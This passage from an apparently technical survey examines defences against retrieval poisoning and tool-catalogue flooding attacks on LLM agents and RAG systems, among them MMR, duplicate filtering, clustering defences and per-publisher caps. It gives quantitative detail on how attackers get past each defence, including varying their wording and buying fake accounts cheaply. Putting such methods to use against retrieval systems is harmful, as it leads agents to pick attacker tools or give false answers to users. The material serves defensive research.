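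ToolFlood's descriptions read like those of real tools, so they may already have the qualities that CRCP had to add. A cross-encoder would probably rate many of them above a legitimate tool with a vague description. No published test settles this, but the closest is Jawad and Brunel's trial of an embedding model trained to match requests with tools. With 30 injected tools, prepared on the same substitute model, domination was 73% with the specialised retriever and 87% with a general one, and the agent picked an attacker's tool for 92% and 95% of requests, respectively. The paper reports conflicting results for 30 tools elsewhere, so only the comparison between retrievers is informative. Better judgement of relevance seems to help, but not enough to stop the attack.

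### Why hybrid search adds little

Hybrid search protects the correct item if the attacker has fooled only one of the two rankings. A common way to merge them, reciprocal rank fusion, gives each item the score

1 / (60 + keyword rank) + 1 / (60 + embedding rank).

Suppose five injected items push the correct one to sixth place in the embedding ranking, but the correct item still ranks first on keywords and all five injected items rank 20th or lower. The correct item scores 1/61 + 1/66 = 0.0315, and the best injected item scores at most 1/61 + 1/80 = 0.0289, so the correct item is first in the merged list. If the injected items instead hold the top five places in both rankings, the correct item is sixth in the merged list and is left out of the results when k = 5.

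Flood documents usually rank highly in both keyword and semantic search without special effort, because text written to match a request in meaning tends to share its words. A document that contains the whole question matches it in both wording and meaning. In Sung and colleagues' tests, the hybrid retriever lost more evidence than either method it combined, BM25 or LSA. Five documents aimed at one SciFact query lowered evidence retention by 6 percentage points with BM25, 9 with LSA and 12 with the hybrid. The hybrid also lost the most on NFCorpus, by a smaller margin.

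Jawad and Brunel tested hybrid search as a defence for tool retrieval, using ToolBench with 100 injected tools, k = 5, text-embedding-3-small as the retriever and GPT-4o as the selector. Without a defence, the domination rate was 89.4% and the selection rate was 84.8%. Combining embeddings with BM25 lowered domination to 85.6% and selection to 84.2%. If the test used all 500 held-out requests, that is 19 fewer fully dominated lists and three fewer selections of an attacker's tool.

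They also tried Llama Prompt Guard, a filter that removes tools whose descriptions look like injected instructions. It changed neither rate because ToolFlood's descriptions contain no instructions. The other four defences they tried remove near-duplicates, vary the results, weigh publishers' reputations or cap the number of tools per publisher. They didn't test a cross-encoder.

In the 2025 version of their ToolCert paper, Yeon and colleagues compared retrievers by a lower bound on how often the agent keeps choosing a suitable tool under attack. The bound was 0.29 with embeddings, 0.24 with a hybrid and 0.14 with BM25. They describe the hybrid as a marginal improvement over embeddings alone, but it did worse in their own figures. This order makes sense if the attacker's tools copy the wording of real ones, since BM25 rewards matching words. The hybrid would then do worse than embeddings alone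 because it mixes in BM25's weaker ranking.

### Answering from each document separately

Aggregation methods accept that some retrieved documents are false and try to limit their influence. RobustRAG, the voting method introduced in 2024, compares the separate answers by their keywords or by the probabilities of the next word. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, criticise this approach for losing information, particularly in long answers. Their own method works as follows:

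1. The language model answers the question from each retrieved document alone. The system drops documents that lead to "I don't know".
2. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions.
3. The system finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents.
4. The language model answers again from that set.

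When the first of ten documents carried a prompt injection, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on NQ was 59.6% with ReliabilityRAG, 57.6% with RobustRAG and 31.2% with no defence. Without an attack, the figures were 66.0%, 60.4% and 66.6%, so ReliabilityRAG lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

Shen and colleagues prove that the chosen set is very likely to contain no malicious document if the attacker controls at most a fifth of a sufficiently long list. If contradictions are detected perfectly, the guarantee holds as long as the attacker controls less than half the list. For a list of ten with two malicious documents, the general theorem requires the detector to find false contradictions in fewer than about 6% of pairs of honest answers. At that limit, it must also miss fewer than about 14% of the real contradictions between honest and malicious answers. The detector they use classifies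 about 91% of pairs correctly on a standard benchmark and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. These accuracies don't translate directly into the theorem's error rates, but they suggest that the guarantee may not hold for a short list and a careful attacker.

Honest documents count only if they contain an answer. Suppose a list of ten has two planted documents that agree on a false answer, one correct document and seven honest ones that don't address the question. The attacker controls only a fifth of the list, but the seven drop out in step 1, and the two planted documents form a larger consistent set than the single correct one. The proof excludes this case by assuming that all honest documents are relevant. That assumption would often fail on SciFact, where most queries have about one correct document.

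The method is also weak against flooding because it favors higher-ranked documents. Shen and colleagues designed it for web search, where they expect high positions to be hard for an attacker to reach. For longer lists, their system draws small random samples of documents, answers from each sample and looks for a consistent set among those answers. Each document gets 90% of the sampling weight of the one ranked above it. On a list of 50, the method held up reasonably well with up to 40% of the documents corrupted, but these were the lowest-ranked documents, and the researchers had prepared the data so that every document was relevant. With the default weights, the bottom 20 places carry only 3.7% of the total weight, while the top five carry 41%.

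A flooding attack fills the top places in the ranking. If an attacker held just the first five of those 50 places, an average of 13 of the system's 20 two-document samples would include at least one planted document. If the attacker held the bottom 20 instead, the average would be between one and two. In embedding search, a high rank means only that a text is similar to the query, and attackers optimise their texts for that similarity.

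### Keeping documents apart inside the model

*Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) separates the documents without a vote. Normally, a language model's internal representation of each document can draw on the documents before it, so a false passage can change how the model represents a correct one. Sparse attention blocks these connections, so the model processes each document independently but can still draw on all of them when it reads the question and writes the answer.

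The table gives results for Llama-8B on NQ. The researchers placed PoisonedRAG-style documents directly in the retrieved list. Each cell shows the rate with ordinary attention, then with sparse attention.

| Planted documents | Attacker's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 36% / 10% | 35% / 37% |
| 1 of 5 | 41% / 17% | 33% / 37% |
| 2 of 10 | 47% / 24% | 27% / 28% |
| 3 of 10 | 55% / 43% | 20% / 20% |
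| 2 of 5 | 52% / 39% | 25% / 23% |

Sparse attention removed almost three-quarters of the attack's successes when one document in ten was planted, but only about a fifth when three in ten were, and in that case correct answers didn't increase. The method requires control over the model's attention, so an operator who uses a model through an API can't apply it. It also lowered accuracy when there was no attack, until the researchers trained the model further.

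### Why flooding defeats the vote

The methods differ in how many honest documents they need:

| Method | Condition | List of 5 | List of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, one document per vote | More than half honest | 3 | 6 |
| ReliabilityRAG, imperfect contradiction checks | At least four-fifths honest, plus limits on errors | 4 | 8 |
| ReliabilityRAG, perfect contradiction checks | More than half honest | 3 | 6 |
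| Sparse attention | No formal minimum; smallest number tested on NQ | 3 | 7 |

When an attacker's texts fill the entire top-k, no correct items remain, and every method in the table can only compare or combine the attacker's texts. Five passages that give the same false answer are perfectly consistent with each other. Even partial flooding can break the conditions these methods depend on, because three planted documents in a list of five are a majority.

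Retrieving a longer list doesn't repair the vote as it does the candidate pool. If a collection contains h honest documents that answer the question, the attacker needs only h + 1 agreeing documents to outvote them, however many irrelevant documents the system also retrieves. Adding honest documents that answer the question raises the number the attacker needs. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' results, in which adding correct documents to the collection sharply reduced PoisonedRAG's success even without a vote.

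Voting has no obvious counterpart for tools, because the descriptions of two tools that send text messages don't contradict each other the way two documents can contradict each other about a date. An agent could call several weather tools and compare the results, but it couldn't do the same when making a payment, and just calling an attacker's tool may be enough to cause harm.

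## Removing duplicates and requiring varied results

A vote among retrieved texts fails once most of them come from one attacker. Other defences act earlier by limiting how similar the retrieved items can be to each other. A duplicate filter deletes any item that is too similar to a higher-ranked one, while maximal marginal relevance (MMR) only lowers its score. Every item in a flood has to resemble the same query, so the items may also resemble each other.

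At best, removing duplicates or requiring varied results would leave one attacker item on each list. By the counting rule, that item could push out only the item at clean rank k, reducing the flood to a single-item injection. The result depends on how similar the attacker's items are and how much harm the remaining one can do.

### How MMR picks a list

Carbonell and Goldstein introduced MMR in 1998 for ranking documents and writing summaries. The rule fills the list one place at a time. At each step it scores every item d left in the candidate pool and takes the one with the highest score:

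MMR(d) = λ · rel(d) − (1 − λ) · max sim(d, s)

Here rel(d) is the item's relevance to the query, and the maximum runs over the items s already on the list. The weight λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 1 the rule reduces to ordinary ranking, and lower values give more weight to variety.

Suppose λ = 0.5 and an attacker's tool is already ranked first. The candidates for second place are another of the attacker's tools and a legitimate tool.

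| Candidate | Relevance | Similarity to first pick | MMR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest tool | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.350 − 0.275 = 0.075 |
| Attacker's tool, if a near-copy of the first | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.400 − 0.475 = −0.075 |
| Attacker's tool, if varied | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.400 − 0.300 = 0.100 |

The honest tool scores higher than the near-copy but lower than the varied tool. With these numbers, the attacker wins whenever the second tool's similarity to the first is below 0.65. At λ = 0.7, which gives variety less weight, the limit rises to about 0.78.

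MMR also can't distinguish a useful alternative from an off-topic item. A tool with a relevance of 0.45 and a similarity of 0.20 to the first pick would score 0.125 and beat all three candidates. Lowering λ to keep out varied attacker tools therefore lets in more legitimate tools that don't fit the request.

MMR applies no similarity penalty when it picks the first item, because the list is still empty. It therefore always picks the most relevant item first, even if that item is the attacker's.

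Determinantal point processes (DPPs) are a newer way to choose varied results. They score a set of items as a whole instead of adding one at a time. *Scaling DPPs for RAG* (2026) applies them to document retrieval, to stop redundant passages from crowding out informative ones. In the standard form, a pair's score is proportional to the square of each item's relevance, multiplied by 1 − s², where s is the similarity between the two. If we leave out the first pick's relevance, which all the pairs share, the honest tool in the example scores 0.34, the near-copy 0.06 and the varied attacker tool 0.41, the same order as under MMR. There seem to be no published tests of DPPs against flooding, but this arithmetic gives little reason to expect them to do better than MMR.

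### Tests on a tool catalogue

Jawad and Brunel tried a duplicate filter and MMR in the same test as hybrid search, with 100 injected tools and GPT-4o choosing from a list of five. The filter deleted any retrieved tool whose cosine similarity to a higher-ranked tool exceeded 0.92. MMR used λ = 0.5 and a pool of 50.

| Defence | Domination rate | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 84.8% |
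| Duplicate removal | 74.6% | 83.6% |
| MMR | 40.2% | 74.6% |

For every 100 requests, MMR cut fully dominated lists by about 49 but selections of an attacker's tool by only ten. Duplicate removal cut fully dominated lists by about 15 and selections of an attacker's tool by one.

Part of the explanation is that the domination rate is all or nothing. A single honest tool in last place is enough to end full domination, even if it can't do the job. The three example lists that illustrated the counting rule also show what MMR changes:

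| Request | Attacker's places before MMR | Attacker's places after MMR |
|---|---|---|
| Check for a disposable email address | Third | None |
| Track learning progress | First to fourth | First |
| Schedule language study | All five | First, third, fourth and fifth |

In the email list, a legitimate tool came first and the attacker's tool closely resembled it, so MMR removed the attacker's tool. In the learning list, the attacker's four tools all had "learning_plan" in their names. MMR kept the most relevant one, dropped the other three and restored three of the four legitimate tools that the flood had pushed out, including CourseTool. Most of the tools in the agent's list were again legitimate, but the attacker's remaining tool was at the top.

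The language list shows how variety helps the attacker. MMR dropped three of the five attacker tools but replaced two of them with review_sessions and comprehensive_learning_plan, which were also attacker tools, from further down the pool. ToolFlood's greedy selection favours tools that cover different requests, so the flood contains several sub-topics, and the attacker's tools can satisfy a rule that requires variety. MemoryTool was the only tool on the new list that wasn't the attacker's, but it was enough for the list to stop counting as dominated.

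Jawad and Brunel attribute the smaller fall in selection to the attacker usually keeping first place, since the top item strongly influences the agent's choice. That is plausible, but the example lists don't include the agent's choices, and the same tools weren't tested in different positions. The first tool is also the closest match to the request, so the agent may choose it for its description. The learning and language examples appear to use tools and requests from MetaTool, although the measured rates are for ToolBench.

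Another possible reason is that the honest tools MMR adds match the request less well. Under MMR, 59.8% of lists contained an honest tool, but GPT-4o avoided the attacker's tools for only 25.4% of requests, so it chose an honest tool from at most 42% of the lists that had one. Without a defence, it did so from at least three-quarters of such lists. An honest tool that stays in a flooded list without a defence must match the request very well, whereas MMR may include one mainly because it differs from the others, as it probably did with decision_journal in the learning list.

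### One remaining passage can be enough

MMR did even less for document retrieval. Sung and colleagues tested it with λ = 0.7 and a pool of 50 against five documents that repeated the query. With the hybrid retriever, exposure was unchanged at 100% on SciFact and 91% on NFCorpus. MMR always keeps the first item, so it cannot prevent exposure on any query where an attacker's document ranks first.

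With MMR, ranking quality improved from 0.183 to 0.234 on SciFact and from 0.160 to 0.164 on NFCorpus. Sung and colleagues don't report evidence retention under MMR, and it can't be calculated from ranking quality. If an attacker's document always ranked first on SciFact, a query's single correct document could score between 0.29 in tenth place and 0.63 in second. An average of 0.234 would then be consistent with any retention rate from 37% to 81%. Retention was 54.7% before MMR, so MMR may have raised or lowered it.

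Ranking quality with MMR was almost the same as with three added documents (0.232). If MMR had reduced the flood to one document without otherwise harming the ranking, quality would have been about 0.328, the value with one added document and no defence. Either several attacker documents remained on many lists, or MMR moved correct documents down while making the results more varied.

*Consistency Is the Attack Surface* also tests the model's answers. The attack adds three differently worded false passages to the candidate pool for each question, and the model reads the top five results. Without a defence, Qwen2.5-7B gave the false answer to 57.6% of the NQ questions for which at least one of these passages reached the top five. With MMR or duplicate removal, the rate was between about 54% and 57%.

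Varied wording is only part of the reason. In a controlled test, the researchers kept the question and the honest evidence the same and changed only the number of false passages:

| False passages on the list | Model gives the false answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% |
| 1 | 48.4% |
| 2 | 54.3% |
| 3 | 57.8% |

Most of the attack's success comes from the first passage. A duplicate filter that grouped all three passages and kept one would lower the success rate by only about nine points. The researchers tested a similar filter that kept the most central passage of each suspicious group, and the attack still succeeded for 48.8% of questions. Removing duplicates can help the correct document return to the results, but it doesn't make the remaining false passage any less persuasive. A larger model might resist a single false passage better.

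### Recognising copies and paraphrases

A duplicate filter also needs a definition of "duplicate". Lee and Kim tested several definitions on their six-passage attack, once with near-identical passages and once with varied ones. The simplest filter divides the number of distinct words two passages share by the total number of distinct words across them, and flags the pair if the result is 0.60 or more. The others compare the passages' E5 embeddings. The last column gives the share of legitimate passage pairs on the same topic that each filter flagged by mistake.

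| Filter | Threshold | Groups of copies caught | Varied groups caught | Honest pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.60 | 100% | 0% | – |
| Embedding similarity | 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Embedding similarity | 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Embedding similarity | 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Checking for word overlap catches every set of copied passages but no set of varied ones. It therefore stops only the weaker attack, because varied passages are much better at planting the attacker's answer.

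The threshold of 0.95 may be a worse compromise than it looks, because the last two columns give the detection rate for groups of six passages but the false-alarm rate for single pairs. Ten honest passages on one topic form 45 pairs. At 0.95, where the false-alarm rate is 1.8% per pair, a filter would flag 0.8 pairs per list on average, and if the pairs were independent, 56% of such lists would have at least one false alarm. At 0.90, the average would be more than five pairs. Real lists usually mix topics, which would lower these figures, but focused questions in a specialised collection could come close to them.

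The thresholds also don't carry over between embedding models, because models differ in how close together they place unrelated texts. Jawad and Brunel's 0.92 and Lee and Kim's 0.95 may therefore represent quite different degrees of similarity.

Lee and Kim also tested a filter that flags text that is highly predictable to GPT-2, a small language model. It caught 95.7% of the copied groups and 99.0% of the varied ones. They give no false-alarm rate, and legitimate encyclopedia passages are often predictable too.

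When a filter finds two near-identical items, it usually keeps the higher-ranked one. If an attacker's near-copy of the correct tool ranks just above the original, the filter deletes the original as the duplicate. One injected item can then exclude a tool of any clean rank, whereas the counting rule would normally require k − r + 1. The same could happen to a document if the attacker copied it and changed one fact. MMR has the same problem because it penalises whichever of the two comes second. ToolFlood doesn't imitate particular tools, so the results above don't measure this risk. A filter could avoid it only by using something other than rank to choose which copy to keep.

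### Rejecting documents that repeat the query

Sung and colleagues tested a filter that compares each document with the query instead of with other documents. It measures how much of the query the document repeats, giving rare words more weight:

coverage = Σ IDF(w) over query words in the document / Σ IDF(w) over all query words

A document that contains the whole query has a coverage of 1. The filter rejects documents whose coverage is at or above a threshold and goes down the 50-document pool until ten pass. The next table gives results for the hybrid retriever, whose clean ranking quality without the filter was 0.465 on SciFact and 0.267 on NFCorpus.

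| Collection | Threshold | Exposure, whole query copied | Exposure, four query words copied | Clean ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.95 | 0% | 78.0% | 0.440 |
| SciFact | 0.40 | 0% | 5.3% | 0.082 |
| NFCorpus | 0.95 | 0% | 22.3% | 0.134 |
| NFCorpus | 0.40 | 0% | 0.3% | 0.065 |

At 0.95, the filter removes every document that copies the whole query. This barely lowers ranking quality on SciFact, where the queries are full sentences and legitimate abstracts rarely contain all their words. On NFCorpus, it halves ranking quality even without an attack. A typical NFCorpus query has only two or three usable words, so a legitimate document about the subject often contains them all, and the filter removes it. For 3% to 4% of NFCorpus queries, fewer than ten documents passed the filter.

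An attacker can avoid the stricter threshold by copying only part of the query. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 stops most of these partial copies too, but makes the search almost useless on both collections. Sung and colleagues point out that the rule was matched to their attack, so its success against whole-query copies is weak evidence that it would stop other attacks. The rule would probably do worse against ToolFlood's descriptions, which express what the requests have in common without quoting any of them.

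The filter may still suit a collection where users ask long questions, provided the operator first measures the loss on ordinary traffic. It would be a poor fit for FAQ pages, because legitimate entries there repeat users' questions on purpose.

### Deleting the whole group

If one false passage causes most of the harm, a defence should remove the entire group instead of keeping one passage from it. Several recent methods do this by treating a tight cluster of passages, all close to the query, as a sign of coordination.

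The defence in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, called CoordGuard, gives each pair of retrieved passages the weight

weight = similarity between the two × the lower of their similarities to the query

CoordGuard links pairs of passages whose weight is well above the median for that list. Linked passages form groups, and each group gets a combined score for similarity, relevance and size. One version always deletes the highest-scoring group. A gated version deletes it only if its score is higher than about 80% of the scores from clean searches. The table shows NQ results for the three-passage attack, including TrustRAG's clustering stage.

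| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 32.8% |
| MMR | about 54–57% | 30.7% |
| Duplicate removal | about 54–57% | 32.8% |
| TrustRAG, clustering stage | 31.3% | 29.9% |
| CoordGuard, gated | 33.1% | 31.5% |
| CoordGuard, always deletes | 21.1% | 25.4% |
| CoordGuard, always deletes, E5 embeddings | 16.7% | 19.2% |

Deleting groups works far better than MMR, but its strongest setting reduces the system's normal accuracy by more than two-fifths. Gating avoids most of that loss but stops fewer attacks.

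A clustering defence must also choose the right group to delete. SeCon-RAG splits the retrieved passages into two clusters and keeps the more self-consistent one. Under this attack, the cluster it keeps is often the attacker's, and the false answer still appeared for 40.7% of questions.

Varied wording helps the attacker less against CoordGuard than against MMR. When the researchers had the three passages support the false answer with unrelated evidence, the attack's success rate rose from 55.8% to 67.8% with no defence but stayed at about 15% against CoordGuard. All three passages still named the subject of the question, which kept their embeddings close together. Passages written to be less coordinated got past CoordGuard more often, with a success rate of 29.0%.

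TrustRAG's results depend more on the attack. In the tests reported in *TRIS*, it removed enough planted documents to bring recall in the top five from zero back to 18%, its level without the attack. It was less effective against the deliberately varied passages in *Divide and Doubt*. Chen and colleagues choose their passages as a set and limit the wording that any two share, whereas an earlier attack, CPA-RAG, checks each passage separately.

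Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, combine duplicate removal with clustering. Their system retrieves ten passages instead of five, removes near-identical ones at a similarity of 0.98, and groups the rest. It then scores each group of three or more by

suspicion = relevance × log(size + 1) / average distance from the group's centre

and deletes the highest-scoring group. With three poisoned passages per HotpotQA question, this cut attack success on Llama-2-13B from 76% to 3% and raised accuracy from 22% to 86%. Retrieving ten passages without the filter left success at 74%, so the grouping did nearly all the work.

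An attacker who split five passages into two themes gained little, succeeding 6% of the time. A stronger attacker wrote 15 candidates, used feedback from the defence, and chose the five that were least clustered but still ranked well. That raised the success rate to 23%, and accuracy was 64%.

These tests are easier than an attack that fills the whole list, because they mostly leave legitimate passages on it. When the attack in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* used five passages against a five-passage list, CoordGuard's failure rate rose from 17.9% to 38.3%. CoordGuard looks for pairs that are more alike than the rest of the list, and there are few such pairs when almost all the passages are similar. If every passage came from the attacker, the system would need to retrieve more passages to find legitimate ones, even with a perfect detector.

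### When honest items are alike

Every method in this section treats similarity as a sign of an attack or as redundancy, but legitimate items are often similar for good reasons. In the disposable-email example, MMR removed the attacker's tool along with two legitimate ones, disposable_email_validation and disposable_email_detection. Their replacements included trashmail and mailtest. The user probably lost nothing, because a tool of the same kind stayed in first place. Removing similar tools would matter if they differed in a detail such as region, price or permissions.

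Agreement between documents is often useful evidence. Jiao and colleagues measured how their filter affects this evidence by adding copies or paraphrases of correct passages, with no attacker present.

| Retrieved passages | Accuracy | Honest passages removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90% | 11.4% |
| With near-identical copies of correct passages | 90% | 27.2% |
| With paraphrases of correct passages | 72% | 35.6% |

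Removing copies was harmless because one of each remained. The paraphrases were different enough to pass the duplicate check but similar enough to form a group, and the filter deleted the whole group. It could also delete news reports of one event or several reference works on one subject.

One case from the paper shows how this happens during an attack. The question is which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. Of the ten passages, five planted ones say Montgomery County, four honest ones correctly say Lehigh County, and one is an apartment listing. The system sets its grouping threshold by finding the largest gap in the passages' distances to their nearest neighbours. Here that gap runs from 0.57 to 0.82, and the threshold falls in the middle, at about 0.70. Only the listing is above it. The other nine passages are put in one group, and the filter deletes them all, leaving only the listing.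 The model still answers correctly, presumably from memory.

The true and false passages in this case are about the same town and the same question, so their embeddings are close. An embedding captures a passage's subject much better than which county the passage names.

Deleting groups of passages lowers accuracy mainly on questions with few sources. In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, 80% of the clean NQ questions on which CoordGuard lowered accuracy had their evidence in a single source, whose passages formed the deleted group. Near-duplicates accounted for only 1% of these questions, so better duplicate removal would not have recovered the loss. On HotpotQA, the version that always deletes a group lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. Operators therefore can't rely on an accuracy loss measured on another collection.

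Refilling the list from further down the ranking helped with attacked questions, and it also makes up for false alarms. For clean questions where CoordGuard had removed an honest group, accuracy was 21.9% with no filter, 14.5% after the deletion and 27.9% after refilling. But when the researchers deliberately allowed the deleted passages as replacements, choosing replacements by relevance brought planted passages back about three-quarters of the time.

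## Limits on publishers and the cost of fake identities

Filters that compare texts struggle against a flood because an attacker can easily reword the texts. But someone still has to publish them. If a hundred tools come from one account, an operator can limit that account without judging any tool's content. Such limits work only if accounts are a reasonable guide to who is behind them, since one person with three accounts looks like three publishers.

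### Two rules tested against ToolFlood

Jawad and Brunel tested two such rules in the same experiment as hybrid search and MMR, with 100 injected tools and GPT-4o choosing from a list of five. One rule limits each publisher to two places on the list. The other adds the publisher's reputation to each tool's score.

| Defence | Domination rate | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 84.8% |
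| MMR | 40.2% | 74.6% |
| Reputation in the score | 56.2% | 68.8% |
| Two tools per publisher | 0% | 41.4% |

The cap had the largest effect of the six defences tested. All 100 tools came from one account, so the attacker could hold at most two places, and full domination was impossible. By the counting rule, two items can push out only tools at clean rank 4 or 5, so the three best honest matches should have stayed on every list. Yet GPT-4o picked one of the attacker's tools for 41.4% of requests, about the same as the 40% expected from random choice if two of the five tools were the attacker's.

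An operator has to apply the per-publisher cap while going down the full ranking. If the system cut the ranking to five tools first and the attacker held all five places, the cap would leave two attacker tools and no honest ones. Cutting to a pool of 50 first has the same weakness, because 100 injected tools can fill it.

The reputation rule used this formula:

score = 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × reputation

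Jawad and Brunel set the reputation of every honest tool to 1 and of every attacker tool to 0.3. An honest tool therefore starts 0.21 ahead, and an attacker's tool needs a similarity 0.30 higher to outrank it (0.21 / 0.7). In the ten ToolBench tasks, the nearest honest tool had an average similarity of about 0.53 to the request, so the attacker would typically need five tools above 0.83. ToolFlood's threshold for counting a tool as covering a request is lower, at 0.70.

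A domination rate of 56.2% is surprisingly high given that handicap. The system may have rescaled the similarities, or applied the formula only to a pool that the flood had mostly filled, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell.

Reputation left more lists fully dominated than MMR did, but GPT-4o chose fewer of the attacker's tools with reputation, probably because the reputation bonus, unlike MMR, favours the honest tools that best match the request.

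Both results depend on assumptions that favor the defense. The attacker used a single account, and the system knew in advance which publishers deserved a low score. If the attacker's reputation rose to 0.9, the similarity advantage needed would fall from 0.30 to about 0.04, and at a reputation of 1 the rule would have no effect. The same rules could apply to documents, with the uploader or website as the publisher, but Jawad and Brunel tested them only on tools.

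### How many accounts defeat a cap

Suppose each publisher can hold at most p places on the list. To push out a tool at clean rank r, the attacker needs at least

(k − r + 1) / p

accounts, rounded up. Here r is the tool's rank after the cap has removed any surplus honest tools.

| Attacker's aim | Places needed | Accounts, one place each | Accounts, two places each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push out clean rank 4, k = 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
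| Push out clean rank 2, k = 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Fill the list, k = 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Fill the list, k = 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Fill the list, k = 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

Three accounts are therefore enough to fill a list of five under the cap that Jawad and Brunel tested. Jawad and Brunel acknowledge that an attacker with a few accounts would get around the cap, but they didn't run that attack. The attacker doesn't need more accounts to target more requests, because the cap limits how many places each publisher gets on a list, not how many items it can have in its catalogue.

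The attacker does have to choose carefully which account publishes each tool. Suppose exactly five attacker tools outrank every honest tool for some request, and the attacker assigned them to accounts at random. The chance that no account holds more than two of the five is 37% with three accounts, 71% with five and 91% with ten.

A more reliable approach would be to build a separate set of tools for each account, with every set covering each request twice. In Jawad and Brunel's test of different quotas, that coverage took 59 tools, so three sets would take about 177, compared with 145 for the ordinary attack with a quota of five. Defeating the cap would then require about a fifth more tools and two extra accounts.

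### What a fake identity costs

Security researchers call such accounts Sybil identities, after a 2002 paper by John Douceur. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) explains that Douceur showed a network without a central authority generally can't stop one party from presenting several identities. A tool catalogue has an operator who could act as that authority. But checking identities is expensive and slows down honest publishers, so many online services instead ask for something that costs a little to obtain, such as a phone number.

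Maleki and colleagues point out that one phone number can often verify several accounts. If the number costs K and supports m accounts, and each account costs a further c, then the cost per account is

K / m + c

when the attacker uses the number fully. An operator who assumes a separate number for every account would estimate K + c.

One example uses prices from a 2014 study of Google accounts. A verification code for one account cost 14 cents, while a SIM card cost 14 to 42 cents and could verify at least five accounts. Solving a CAPTCHA and getting an email address added about half a cent per account. Verifying each account separately cost about 14.6 cents, but sharing a SIM card among five accounts reduced this to between 3.4 and 9 cents each. An operator who assumed separate verification would estimate 1.6 to 4.3 times the actual cost. Sharing was common in the study, where 58% of abusive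 accounts used phone numbers linked to five or more accounts.

At those prices, the three accounts that defeat the cap would cost 16 to 44 cents in total. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives more recent figures and introduces an index of what vendors charge to verify a fake account by text message. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo identification.

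Three verifications would therefore cost 78 cents at the US average and nearly $15 in Japan. Japan's rules protect a catalogue only if it requires Japanese numbers, because an attacker can otherwise buy verifications wherever they are cheapest. Purchased verifications sometimes fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large vendor and over 90% with another. Even at 21%, verifying three accounts would take about 14 attempts, or less than $4 at the average US price.

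### Counting what the accounts share

Maleki and colleagues show that raising the price of an account can burden honest publishers instead of attackers. In their example with the more expensive SIM card, an honest publisher who needs one account buys a 14-cent code, while an attacker who needs 60 accounts buys 12 SIM cards. Adding a cent to the price of a code therefore costs the honest publisher a cent and doesn't affect the attacker, whereas adding a cent to the price of a SIM card costs only the attacker, who pays 12 cents more in total.

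Limiting the number of accounts per phone number works better in their model. A limit of three removes the whole saving from sharing a 42-cent SIM card and leaves the price of a single account unchanged. Charging for every account to cut the operator's overestimate to 20% would make an honest account 2.3 times as expensive.

But an attacker needs only three accounts to fill a list of five, so a limit of three accounts per phone number would restore the intended price without preventing the flood. An operator could instead apply the cap on list places to the phone number, payment card or domain, so that accounts sharing one of these count as a single publisher. This would sometimes merge honest publishers who share an office phone or a company card. Maleki and colleagues similarly note that shared resources can help a defender see connections between accounts but don't prove that one party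 controls them.

Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, has such a limit. It accepts only a certain number of volunteer-run relays per internet address, and in 2023 it raised that number from two to eight. Maleki and colleagues calculated how this changed the cost of controlling a quarter of the relays that serve as directories for hidden websites. At the network's size before the change, an attacker would have needed 938 relays. The number of addresses needed fell from 469 to 118, and the estimated cost fell by between 8% and 72%, depending on how expensive an address is compared with running a relay. These are modelled costs, and nobody has shown that an attacker took advantage of the change.

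### Buying or earning a reputation

Ranking by reputation is harder to defeat with new accounts, but an attacker can buy older ones. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026), a security company's survey of account sellers, found sites advertising aged accounts, high-karma Reddit accounts and accounts that had already passed identity checks. One shop listed new Twitter accounts at $9 and old ones at $20, roughly double the price. These are sellers' advertisements, and some of the accounts may not work. The survey doesn't cover accounts on tool catalogues, but it suggests that account age alone is a weak basis for reputation.

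A stronger approach bases reputation on who uses a tool. *TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) adapts PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, to software agents. An agent gains reputation when reputable agents call on it, and paid work can count for more. New fake accounts gain little by calling on one another because they have little reputation to pass on. The method also tracks reputation by subject, so an agent that earned its reputation in medicine gets little credit for legal work.

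Seliuchenko reports that Sybil attacks and similar manipulation lowered the precision of the top five results by at most four percentage points. The test network had only 50 agents, fewer than the number of tools in a typical ToolFlood attack, so the test doesn't show how the method would perform with a catalogue of thousands. An attacker could also make the injected tools work properly for a while and earn reputation from real users.

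### What tool catalogues require

The main catalogues differ widely in what they ask of publishers, according to documentation from Model Context Protocol, Smithery, OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Catalogue | What a new publisher must provide | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Official MCP Registry | Proof of control over a GitHub account or a domain | Format and length rules; staff can remove entries later |
| Smithery | The public web address of a server | Automatic scan; vendor verification comes after publication |
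| GPT Store | Closed to new GPTs from personal accounts | Automatic policy checks where publishing is still possible |
| ChatGPT plugins | Individual or business identity verification | Review |
| Anthropic's directories | A submission that meets its software policy | Initial and continuing review |

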